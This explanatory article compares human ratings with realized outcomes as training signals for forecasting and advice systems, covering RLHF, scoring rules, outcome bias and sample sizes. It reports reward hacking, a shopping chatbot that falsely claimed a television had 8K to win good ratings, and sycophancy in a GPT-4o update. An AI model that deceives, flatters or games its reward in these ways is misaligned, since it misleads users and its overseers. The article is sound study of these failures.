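# Human Ratings or Realized Outcomes as a Training Signal When the Truth Arrives Late

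## What are the two training signals, and what changes when the truth arrives late?

A training signal is a number that rates each output of a machine-learning system as better or worse. Training adjusts the system so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. When the system predicts the future, or judges something nobody can check yet, its developers can get this number in two main ways. They can ask people for a preference rating, which is a score or a choice between two outputs, given before anyone knows the result. Or they can wait and compute the number from the realized outcome, which is what happened after the system gave its output.

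Suppose someone asks a language model in December whether the Bank of England will lower its main interest rate by the end of March, and the model answers 70% and gives a page of reasons. A rater can judge immediately whether the reasons are coherent and whether 70% is close to the rater's own guess. By the end of March, less than four months later, everyone knows whether the bank cut the rate.

A stock pick has a less clear-cut outcome. The rater sees today's price and an argument for buying the company's shares. A year later, the return is known, usually measured as an excess return, which is the share's return minus that of a market index over the same period. But the one-year period is a choice, and the same pick can look good after a month and bad after five years.

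Suppose a system reads a chest X-ray and reports a small shadow on the lung as probably harmless. A radiologist who rates that reading looks at the same image and agrees or disagrees within minutes. A biopsy could show within weeks whether the shadow was cancer. A follow-up scan would take months, and learning whether the patient survives would take years. If nobody orders a biopsy or a scan, we may never learn whether the reading was right.

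### How ratings become a reward

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the textbook version. The researchers, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text, and fine-tuned it on good answers that about 40 contractors wrote to a set of prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, and each pair records which of two outputs ranked higher.

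To get from pairs to numbers, RLHF borrows a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, derives it from the assumption that every output has a hidden score r. The probability that a judge prefers output A to output B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)) = 1 / (1 + exp(rB − rA))

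The probability that one output is preferred to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Nobody observes these scores, so a second language model, the reward model, learns to produce them. It takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Its training minimizes −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large when the reward model scores the rejected output well above the one the contractor chose.

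The reward model now judges answers in place of the contractors. The model under training, called the policy in reinforcement learning, answers a new prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy toward answers that score higher. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because a policy that drifts far enough can find outputs that the reward model overrates.

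The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which the researchers considered high for such varied tasks. The signal is also purely comparative. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. A rater who sees two forecasts about the Bank of England, one at 60% and one at 80%, has to choose by the arguments and a personal hunch, and what the bank does in March has no effect on the reward.

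### Outcome rewards when checking is immediate

An outcome reward is a training reward computed from the realized outcome, without using a judge's opinion of the output. These rewards are easiest to set up in mathematics and programming, where the outcome is known almost immediately.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model named R1-Zero by checking its answers automatically. The model put its final answer to each maths problem in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against test cases. The only other reward was for laying out the response in the required format. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek deliberately left out learned reward models because it had found them vulnerable to reward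 hacking, in which the model being trained raises the measured reward in ways that don't serve the intended goal.

DeepSeek's finished model, R1, learned from both signals. The company used rules to grade mathematics and code, and reward models to grade general requests, which have no answer key. Another language model, a cheap substitute for human raters, made the comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

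Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turned these rewards into changes in the model. PPO typically needs an extra network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question, 16 for R1-Zero, and uses their average reward as the estimate. It then compares each answer's reward with that average. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it, so the update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the comparison provides no training signal.

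The original form of GRPO also divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that this step causes overconfidence when outcomes depend on chance. Researchers still use the original form, as in *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026). GRPO can use rewards from any source, and *DeepSeekMath* ran it on the scores of a reward model.

### Scoring a probability

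A 70% forecast that the Bank of England will cut interest rates can't be marked right or wrong like the answer to a sum, whatever the bank does, so an outcome reward for forecasts needs a rule for comparing a probability with a yes or a no. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed this problem for weather forecasts. The Brier score, in the form now common for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the bank cuts and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not.

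Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of a cut is 70%, and consider four things they might report:

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
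| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The 90% row, for example, comes from 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. For any report p, the expected Brier score is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², so moving away from 70% in either direction worsens the expected score. Some plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, not squared, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling until p reaches 100%. A model trained on that rule would learn to report 100% for any event more likely than not.

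Honest probabilities can still be inaccurate, and one way to check is to compare many of them with what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if events occur as often as its probabilities imply, so that 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far forecasts fall short of this. To compute it, one groups the forecasts by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that occurred, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For example, suppose a model gives 80% to 60 events, of which 42 happen, and 30% to 40 events, of which 12 happen. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the ECE is 6 points.

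A forecaster with no skill can have a low ECE. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score does reflect skill. This forecaster would average 0.21, while one who correctly predicted each day with certainty would average 0.

### When the event has yet to happen

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, combined these pieces for news events. They froze a collection of articles at a given date, generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next, and gave a 32-billion-parameter language model only material published up to that date. The model worked through each question four times, ending each attempt with a probability. A second language model, which had access to later articles but not to the forecasts, determined whether the event had occurred.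 A question's resolution is the moment when its answer becomes known and goes on record.

The reward was the log score, and the update compared each attempt's score with the average of the four, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the attempts end at 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%, and the event happens. The log scores are −0.11, −0.36, −0.51 and −0.92, which average −0.47, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to 90% and 70% and weakens the rest. If the event had not happened, the 90% attempt would have scored lowest.

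The method improved the model's forecasts without any waiting, because every event had already resolved when training began. The events also had to resolve after the model's original training data ended, or the model might have memorized the answers. Plenty of events fit between those two dates when questions resolve in days or weeks, as these did. But a five-year question posed after the data ends will resolve when the model is at least five years out of date. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by a group building AI tools for reasoning, names the long-term consequences of vaccines and the effects of policy as cases where outcome data ranges from expensive to impossible to gather.

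Outcomes differ from ratings partly because they can arrive late, so the reward for today's output may come after the developers have replaced the system. Outcomes also depend on chance, and an event soundly forecast at 70% still fails to happen three times in ten. Some outcomes are never observed, as when nobody orders a biopsy. A system can also game a reward tied to an event, or to the record of an event, by influencing either one without improving its forecast.

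### Grading steps and grading final answers

Researchers use the word "outcome" in a second sense that is easy to confuse with this one. In work on reasoning, outcome supervision means grading only the final answer, and process supervision means grading each step on the way to it. That is a choice about which part of the output to grade. Whether the grade comes from an opinion or from a fact is a separate choice, and all four combinations exist:

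| | Graded by opinion | Graded against facts |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer or whole output | A contractor ranks complete answers | A program compares the final number with the answer key, or scores a forecast at resolution |
| Each reasoning step | An annotator marks the first mistaken step | A logic checker tests whether the step follows from its premises |

The two choices are often made together, so they are easy to confuse. Ought describes two versions of an adviser on trades and other business decisions. In the outcome-based version, developers train it on business returns, so it picks actions that look good in hindsight. In the process-based version, it imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. The versions therefore differ on both choices. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) separates the two, and treats people's preferences between whole answers as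 an extension of outcome supervision, though those preferences need not depend on any fact about the world. The term "outcome reward model" adds to the confusion because it usually means a model that has learned to predict whether a final answer is correct, and those predictions can be wrong.

Grading only the final answer can leave errors in a model's reasoning, even when the grade is a matter of fact. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on grade-school problems. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model gave the correct answer, 12, but its solution stated that there are two days in a day. When the researchers directly reinforced final-answer correctness, at least 12.4% of solutions with a correct final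 answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. Training on final answers and training on full worked solutions produced similar final-answer error rates.

An opinion can be a better training signal than an outcome. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) labelled whole solutions to maths problems in two ways, by having a large reward model judge them and by checking the final answer. Reward models trained on the judge's labels were noticeably better at picking correct solutions out of 500 candidates. The paper attributes this to false positives, because the answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Reward models trained on labels for each step did better than both.

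Step grades can come from a program's checks instead of opinions. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) used a logic program, Z3, to check whether the conclusion of each step in a formal argument followed from its premises. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also has a program check each step, on the grounds that a learned judge can be gamed. Few real forecasts are formal enough to check completely this way, but parts of them are. When a model recommends a stock, a developer can compare the revenue figures in the recommendation with the company's accounts that same day, a year before anyone can compute the excess return.

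## How far do people's ratings depart from what later happens?

Rating a forecast involves making your own. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 30% chance that the Bank of England will cut interest rates, and prefers whichever forecast they expect to earn the better (lower) Brier score. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, they will rate a forecast of 30% highest. Training on this rater's preferences teaches the model to answer 30%, even if the model has better evidence than the rater. If the true chance is 70%, an answer of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.37, compared with 0.21 for 70%. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the rater's error of 0.4.

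Hiring more raters helps when some guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel, but it doesn't help with an error they all share. The output being rated can also change what raters believe, and then training can make the error larger.

### When forecasters miss in the same direction

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts about AI with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

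| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
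| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Solution announced in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than those of most experts, superforecasters and members of the public, but still far too low.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Most of the AI researchers in the survey would probably have given a model poor ratings for making the same forecast that month, but an outcome reward would have favoured the model a little over a year later.

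Todd chose which forecasts to score and graded some of his own. Most of the forecasts concern a single surge in AI progress, so their errors are closer to one large miss than to many independent ones. The forecasters did well on other questions, and most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record shows that experts, the public and people selected for forecasting skill can all miss in the same direction, in which case averaging their ratings would keep the error. It doesn't show that people generally underestimate change.

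### Rating advice before and after a purchase

The forecasters in Todd's comparison made mistakes even though no model was rewarded for misleading them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model's reward depends on what raters expect in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise customers, and compared ratings given at the end of the conversation with ratings given after the customer had seen the consequences.

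They define a user's utility as the total value of what happens after the conversation, once the user acts on the advice, with later events counting for less. A person who rates the conversation as it ends has to guess this value. The paper distinguishes two ways of estimating it:

- The **foresight value** is the utility that the person expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
- The **hindsight value** is the utility expected under a separate model of the world, whose picture of the facts doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

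Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. The foresight value rises, because the customer now expects to be happy with the television. The hindsight value falls if the customer buys it. The chatbot's words can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the customer does.

The experiment had three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each one, the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's dietary options. The chatbot had the full list of features, though some entries were unspecified. The customer couldn't see the list and had to ask. The researchers then computed the customer's true utility as follows:

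- 0 if the customer bought nothing.
- −1 if the purchase didn't meet the customer's requirement.
- Otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

A customer needed a television with 8K resolution and wanted the cheapest one. Option A ($1,860) and option C ($1,438) had 8K, but the listing for option B ($1,010) didn't specify the resolution. Buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77, and buying B scores −1 if it turns out not to have 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. One trained on ratings made in hindsight correctly recommended C.

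A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, their purchases, the consequences and the ratings, and no people took part in the training. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 preference pairs, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. In each pair, the simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two different stores and chose the better service. In the immediate version, the customer chose straight after the conversations. In the main hindsight version, called partial hindsight, the customer first bought something and learned whether it met the requirement.

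These are the marketplace results for a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B and trained with PPO. The researchers rescaled satisfaction to run from −1 to 1, like utility:

| Training signal | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the chatbot's own smaller model simulating the outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

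As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while utility fell. A satisfaction of 0.97 is about 4.9 on the original five-point scale. An average utility of −0.71 means that customers would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, it also means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement.

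The last row of the table tests a prediction of the theory. A weaker model simulates outcomes less accurately, but the chatbot can't influence those errors through what it says, so it gains nothing by misleading the customer. Utility fell only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.12.

Training on shopping conversations also affected performance on other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers, a Llama-3-8B model's score fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings. It scored 58% when trained on hindsight ratings instead.

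### Did real customers react the same way?

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service twice, once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

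| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, there was no significant correlation between a customer's first rating and the utility that customer got.

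The researchers also checked whether their simulated customers behaved like real ones. They took ten scenarios from the training set, asked 30 people to judge each, and compared the majority's preferred store with the language model's. The two matched in all ten scenarios, and the simulated purchases matched people's choices 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, so the true rate of agreement on the preferred store could still be around 70%. Majority votes also hide disagreement among the 30 people.

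The settings made deception easy because customers couldn't look up the features themselves. Real shoppers can usually read the product page before paying, so the gap would probably be smaller for them. It could be just as large for a patient who asks about a scan or an investor who relies on an adviser's research.

Raters with hindsight also missed some bad advice. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81. They would have learned afterwards that it had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper model did too, so they had no reason to complain. The researchers also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the rater sees the full information.

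A purchase is also quick to evaluate, while many consequences take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much value a rater can miss by looking only N steps ahead. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the steps after N can account for up to γ^(N+1) of the total possible value. A rater who looks ten steps ahead can therefore miss up to 31% of that value when γ = 0.9 and up to 90% when γ = 0.99. So raters need to look much further ahead when distant consequences matter almost as much as immediate ones.

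### Why confident answers get better ratings

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) found that people choosing between two financial advisers tended to prefer the one who gave more extreme, overconfident probabilities. Radzevick and Moore (2011) found that competition for customers made advisers more overconfident. A language model trained on ratings is in a similar position, because its reward depends on which answer people choose.

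Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how tone affects people's ability to notice errors. They instructed language models to answer in a cautious or an assertive tone, and hid the instruction from the raters. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, they found:

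| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The researchers acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. Still, the crowdworkers could have looked the facts up, yet they missed most of the errors the researchers found in the assertive answers.

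Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't establish that tone caused the higher scores, since good answers may sound more assertive.

Reward models also learn to prefer confident answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. Language models also stated high confidence more often after RLHF than before it.

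The effect on calibration was less consistent. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama-3-8B, expected calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because the model often became more accurate. On grade-school maths problems with written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, which narrowed the gap between its high stated confidence and its performance.

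Their main remedy is to retrain the reward model to score high confidence higher on answers that raters chose, and low confidence higher on answers that raters rejected. This reduced calibration error in most of their tests. But it still relies on raters to identify the better answer, so if raters chose a false one, the reward model learns to score high confidence in it higher.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model on a standard ranking at the time, by adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

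A model trained on such rewards does better by leaving out the hedge, whether or not its answer is right. A log score instead penalizes a wrong forecast more the more confident it was. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% scores −4.6 and a forecast of 50% scores −0.7.

Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's bias against hedging without retraining it, by removing a direction in its internal activations that corresponded to hedging. The same kind of correction didn't work well for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

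*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that recent language models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without hedging. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. The study didn't test whether training on ratings caused this behavior.

People respond to accurate hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed on exactly the statements that were wrong. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. When the system hedged according to its own uncertainty estimate, 31% of the hedges fell on correct statements, and the researchers found no significant effect on acceptance. So accurate hedges would help users, but the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalize hedging even on wrong answers.

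### User feedback and sycophancy at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, so their feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

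Before the launch, users seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B tests had the same weakness as the first ratings in the shopping study, because both measured how people felt before they had experienced the consequences. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

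OpenAI still considers the thumbs data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky. The two positions are compatible, because a thumbs-down can flag a real mistake even if some users click thumbs-up because they enjoyed hearing that they were right.

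### Do people judge better once they know the result?

Early ratings can be so misleading that it seems natural to ask people to rate advice after they know how it turned out. The main objection is that they may then credit or blame the advice for luck. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested this in five experiments.

In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had faced the same odds in both versions.

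Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Students gave the successful version a higher rating in 44% of pairs, the same rating in 46% and a lower one in 9%. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should have taken the outcome into account, and seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to the successful decisions.

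Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this experiment with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version of a decision, so nobody could compare the two versions. Outcomes again affected people's judgements of the decision.

In another of the original experiments, a student made two choices between decks of cards, with a red card winning $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown mixture. In one version the student tried the mystery deck first, drew a losing black card and switched to the ordinary deck. This was sensible, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck contains fewer red ones. In another version the student won with the mystery deck and then switched, which made less sense. Both students got the same result on their second draw as on their first. Afterwards, participants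 said whether they would let the student choose for them in future:

| What happened | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won twice, after the worse switch | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Lost twice, after the better switch | 3 | 12 | 14 |

How much these results weaken the case for hindsight ratings depends on why the outcome was good or bad. Baron and Hershey gave participants all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so the outcome told them nothing new about the quality of the decision. They point out that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the decision maker knew something that the judge didn't. The shopping chatbot, for example, had a list of features that the customer couldn't see. When the customer discovers that the television lacks 8K, this bad outcome has very little to do with luck and shows that the chatbot's claim was false.

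The objection is much stronger for forecasts and investments. If a recommended share falls 20%, the investor may blame the adviser for bad reasoning when an unforeseeable event caused the fall.

Collecting many hindsight ratings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, as another of Baron and Hershey's experiments suggests. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Participants rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30:

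| His choice | If the gamble won | If the gamble lost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Take the $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

Weighting these ratings by the 80% and 20% chances gives an average of 4.7 for the gamble and 10.5 for the certain $200. A model trained on many such ratings would learn to take the $200, while one rewarded with the money would learn to gamble. The participants' preference may partly reflect a reasonable dislike of risk, so the money isn't automatically the better target. But if the goal is to maximize average returns, hindsight ratings would teach the wrong choice here even with unlimited data.

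When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest reanalysing it from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. Someone rating an AI adviser could check its factual claims against what happened, and judge its reasoning using only the information available when it gave the advice.

### What ratings do well

Ratings are fast, which matters when a system is already in use. OpenAI started releasing the GPT-4o update on a Thursday, and by Sunday it was clear from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. If the company had waited to measure whether users' lives had got worse, the update could have stayed in place for months.

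People are also good at noticing faults that are visible in the answer itself. As a check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a model's answer to a different question, and the crowdworkers rated it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. They also agreed closely on whether a model had refused a reasonable request, and refusals lowered overall scores more than any other fault. They agreed less about factual errors, which take more work to check, and those errors affected overall scores less.

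A rater can also assess the reasoning behind a recommendation, while a single result may be weak evidence of whether that reasoning was sound. The student who lost twice had made the better switch, and someone could have worked that out from the odds without seeing the second card. Similarly, an analyst can notice that an argument for buying a share counts the same revenue twice, even if the share later rises.

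Some harms never appear in the outcome that developers choose to measure. The utility formula in the shopping study includes only whether the product is suitable and what it cost. A chatbot that insulted a customer, or pressed them for private information, would still score 1 if the customer bought the cheapest suitable television. GPT-4o's problems were also hard to express as an outcome, since no standard record shows that a chatbot encouraged someone's anger. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch, and the clearest warning came from testers who thought the model seemed slightly off.

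## How much can be learned from one noisy outcome?

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one model forecasts 70% while another forecasts 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the 70% forecast gets 0.09, where lower is better. If it doesn't happen, the 90% forecast gets 0.81 and the 70% forecast gets 0.49. The overconfident model therefore scores better 70% of the time, even though its expected score is worse, at 0.25 compared with 0.21.

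The overconfident model usually scores better by 0.08 but occasionally scores worse by 0.32, so comparing the two models on a single event would probably favor the wrong one.

### How many events does it take to compare two forecasters?

Luck in each event can hide the average gap of 0.04. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the variance of the difference between two forecasts' Brier scores on one event as 4q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₂)², where q is the true chance and p₁ and p₂ are the forecasts. Here that is 4 × 0.21 × 0.04 = 0.0336, so the standard deviation is 0.183.

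Over n independent events of this kind, the average gap has a standard error of 0.183/√n. An average gap is conventionally considered statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A gap of 0.04 reaches that threshold when 0.04 = 1.96 × 0.183/√n, which gives an n of about 80 events.

Even 80 events give only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because the observed gap falls below its expected value about half the time. Smaller errors take far more events to detect. If the true chance is 70%, the numbers are:

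| Overconfident forecast | Expected gap from a 70% forecast | Events until the gap equals 1.96 standard errors | Events for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04 | 81 | 165 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 323 | 659 |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 1,291 | 2,637 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of events needed to detect it, because the expected gap shrinks with the square of the error, while the random variation shrinks only in proportion to the error.

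*Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) shows that the difference between two forecasters' scores estimates the difference in their true accuracy, even though nobody knows the true probabilities of the events. The effect of luck is also limited, because 4q(1 − q) is never more than 1. MacKay derives a rule of thumb from this limit. If two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, a gap of more than 0.02 between their scores over 100 questions is convincing. MacKay won a departmental tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, and concludes that this was probably luck.

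Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* describes a simulation of the same problem with the log score. A forecaster who was wrong by 6.5 points on average still beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. The simulation assumes independent questions, and related questions would make luck matter more.

With many contestants, winning is even weaker evidence of skill. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found in simulations that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than most people would guess to be one of the best forecasters, because there are many mediocre contestants and only one of them has to get lucky. A developer who trains 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score on 100 questions has the same problem.

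### When do noisy outcomes beat biased ratings?

Training makes thousands of small updates, and the luck in them partly cancels out, so it doesn't have to establish which of two forecasts is better on any particular question. The choice between outcomes and ratings therefore depends on which gives the more accurate signal after averaging.

Suppose developers want to know how often a certain kind of event happens. If a single outcome has standard deviation s, the average of n independent outcomes has an expected squared error of s²/n. If raters share a fixed bias b, the squared error of their average rating is at least b², however many raters there are. Outcomes are therefore more accurate when

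s²/n < b², or n > s²/b²

For a yes-or-no event, s is at most 0.5, reached when the chance is 50%. At that value, if raters are wrong by 10 points, b is 0.1 and outcomes give a more accurate estimate once there are more than 0.25/0.01 = 25 of them. A bias of 5 points raises the threshold to 100, and a bias of 1 point raises it to 2,500. Raters also disagree, which makes small panels less accurate. A single rater with a bias of 0.1 and random errors of 0.2 has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, so more than five outcomes are enough to give a better estimate.

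In the opening example, a rater who believes 90% has a bias of 0.2, and s² is 0.21. Six outcomes are enough to give a smaller expected error than this rater, but it takes about 80 before the expected gap between the two forecasts reaches significance. Significance takes many more outcomes because it requires strong evidence that one forecast is better.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

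- The outcomes are independent. If every pair has a correlation of r, the expected squared error of their average never falls below r × s². With s = 0.5 and b = 0.1, a correlation of 0.02 raises the crossover from 25 outcomes to 49. With a correlation of 0.05, outcomes never catch up, because their squared error stays above 0.0125 and the raters' is 0.01. Todd's forecasts about AI, most of which depended on a single surge in progress, show how this can happen.
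- The outcomes all measure the same thing. The Bank of England makes each decision only once, so the other outcomes have to come from similar decisions. If those differ in some important way, their average has a bias of its own.
- The record of outcomes is unbiased. If hospitals learn the result only for patients whom a doctor sent for a test, collecting more results won't correct for the missing ones.
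- The raters' bias stays the same size. This assumption usually fails during training, and the failure favours outcomes.

### Why training increases the bias of ratings

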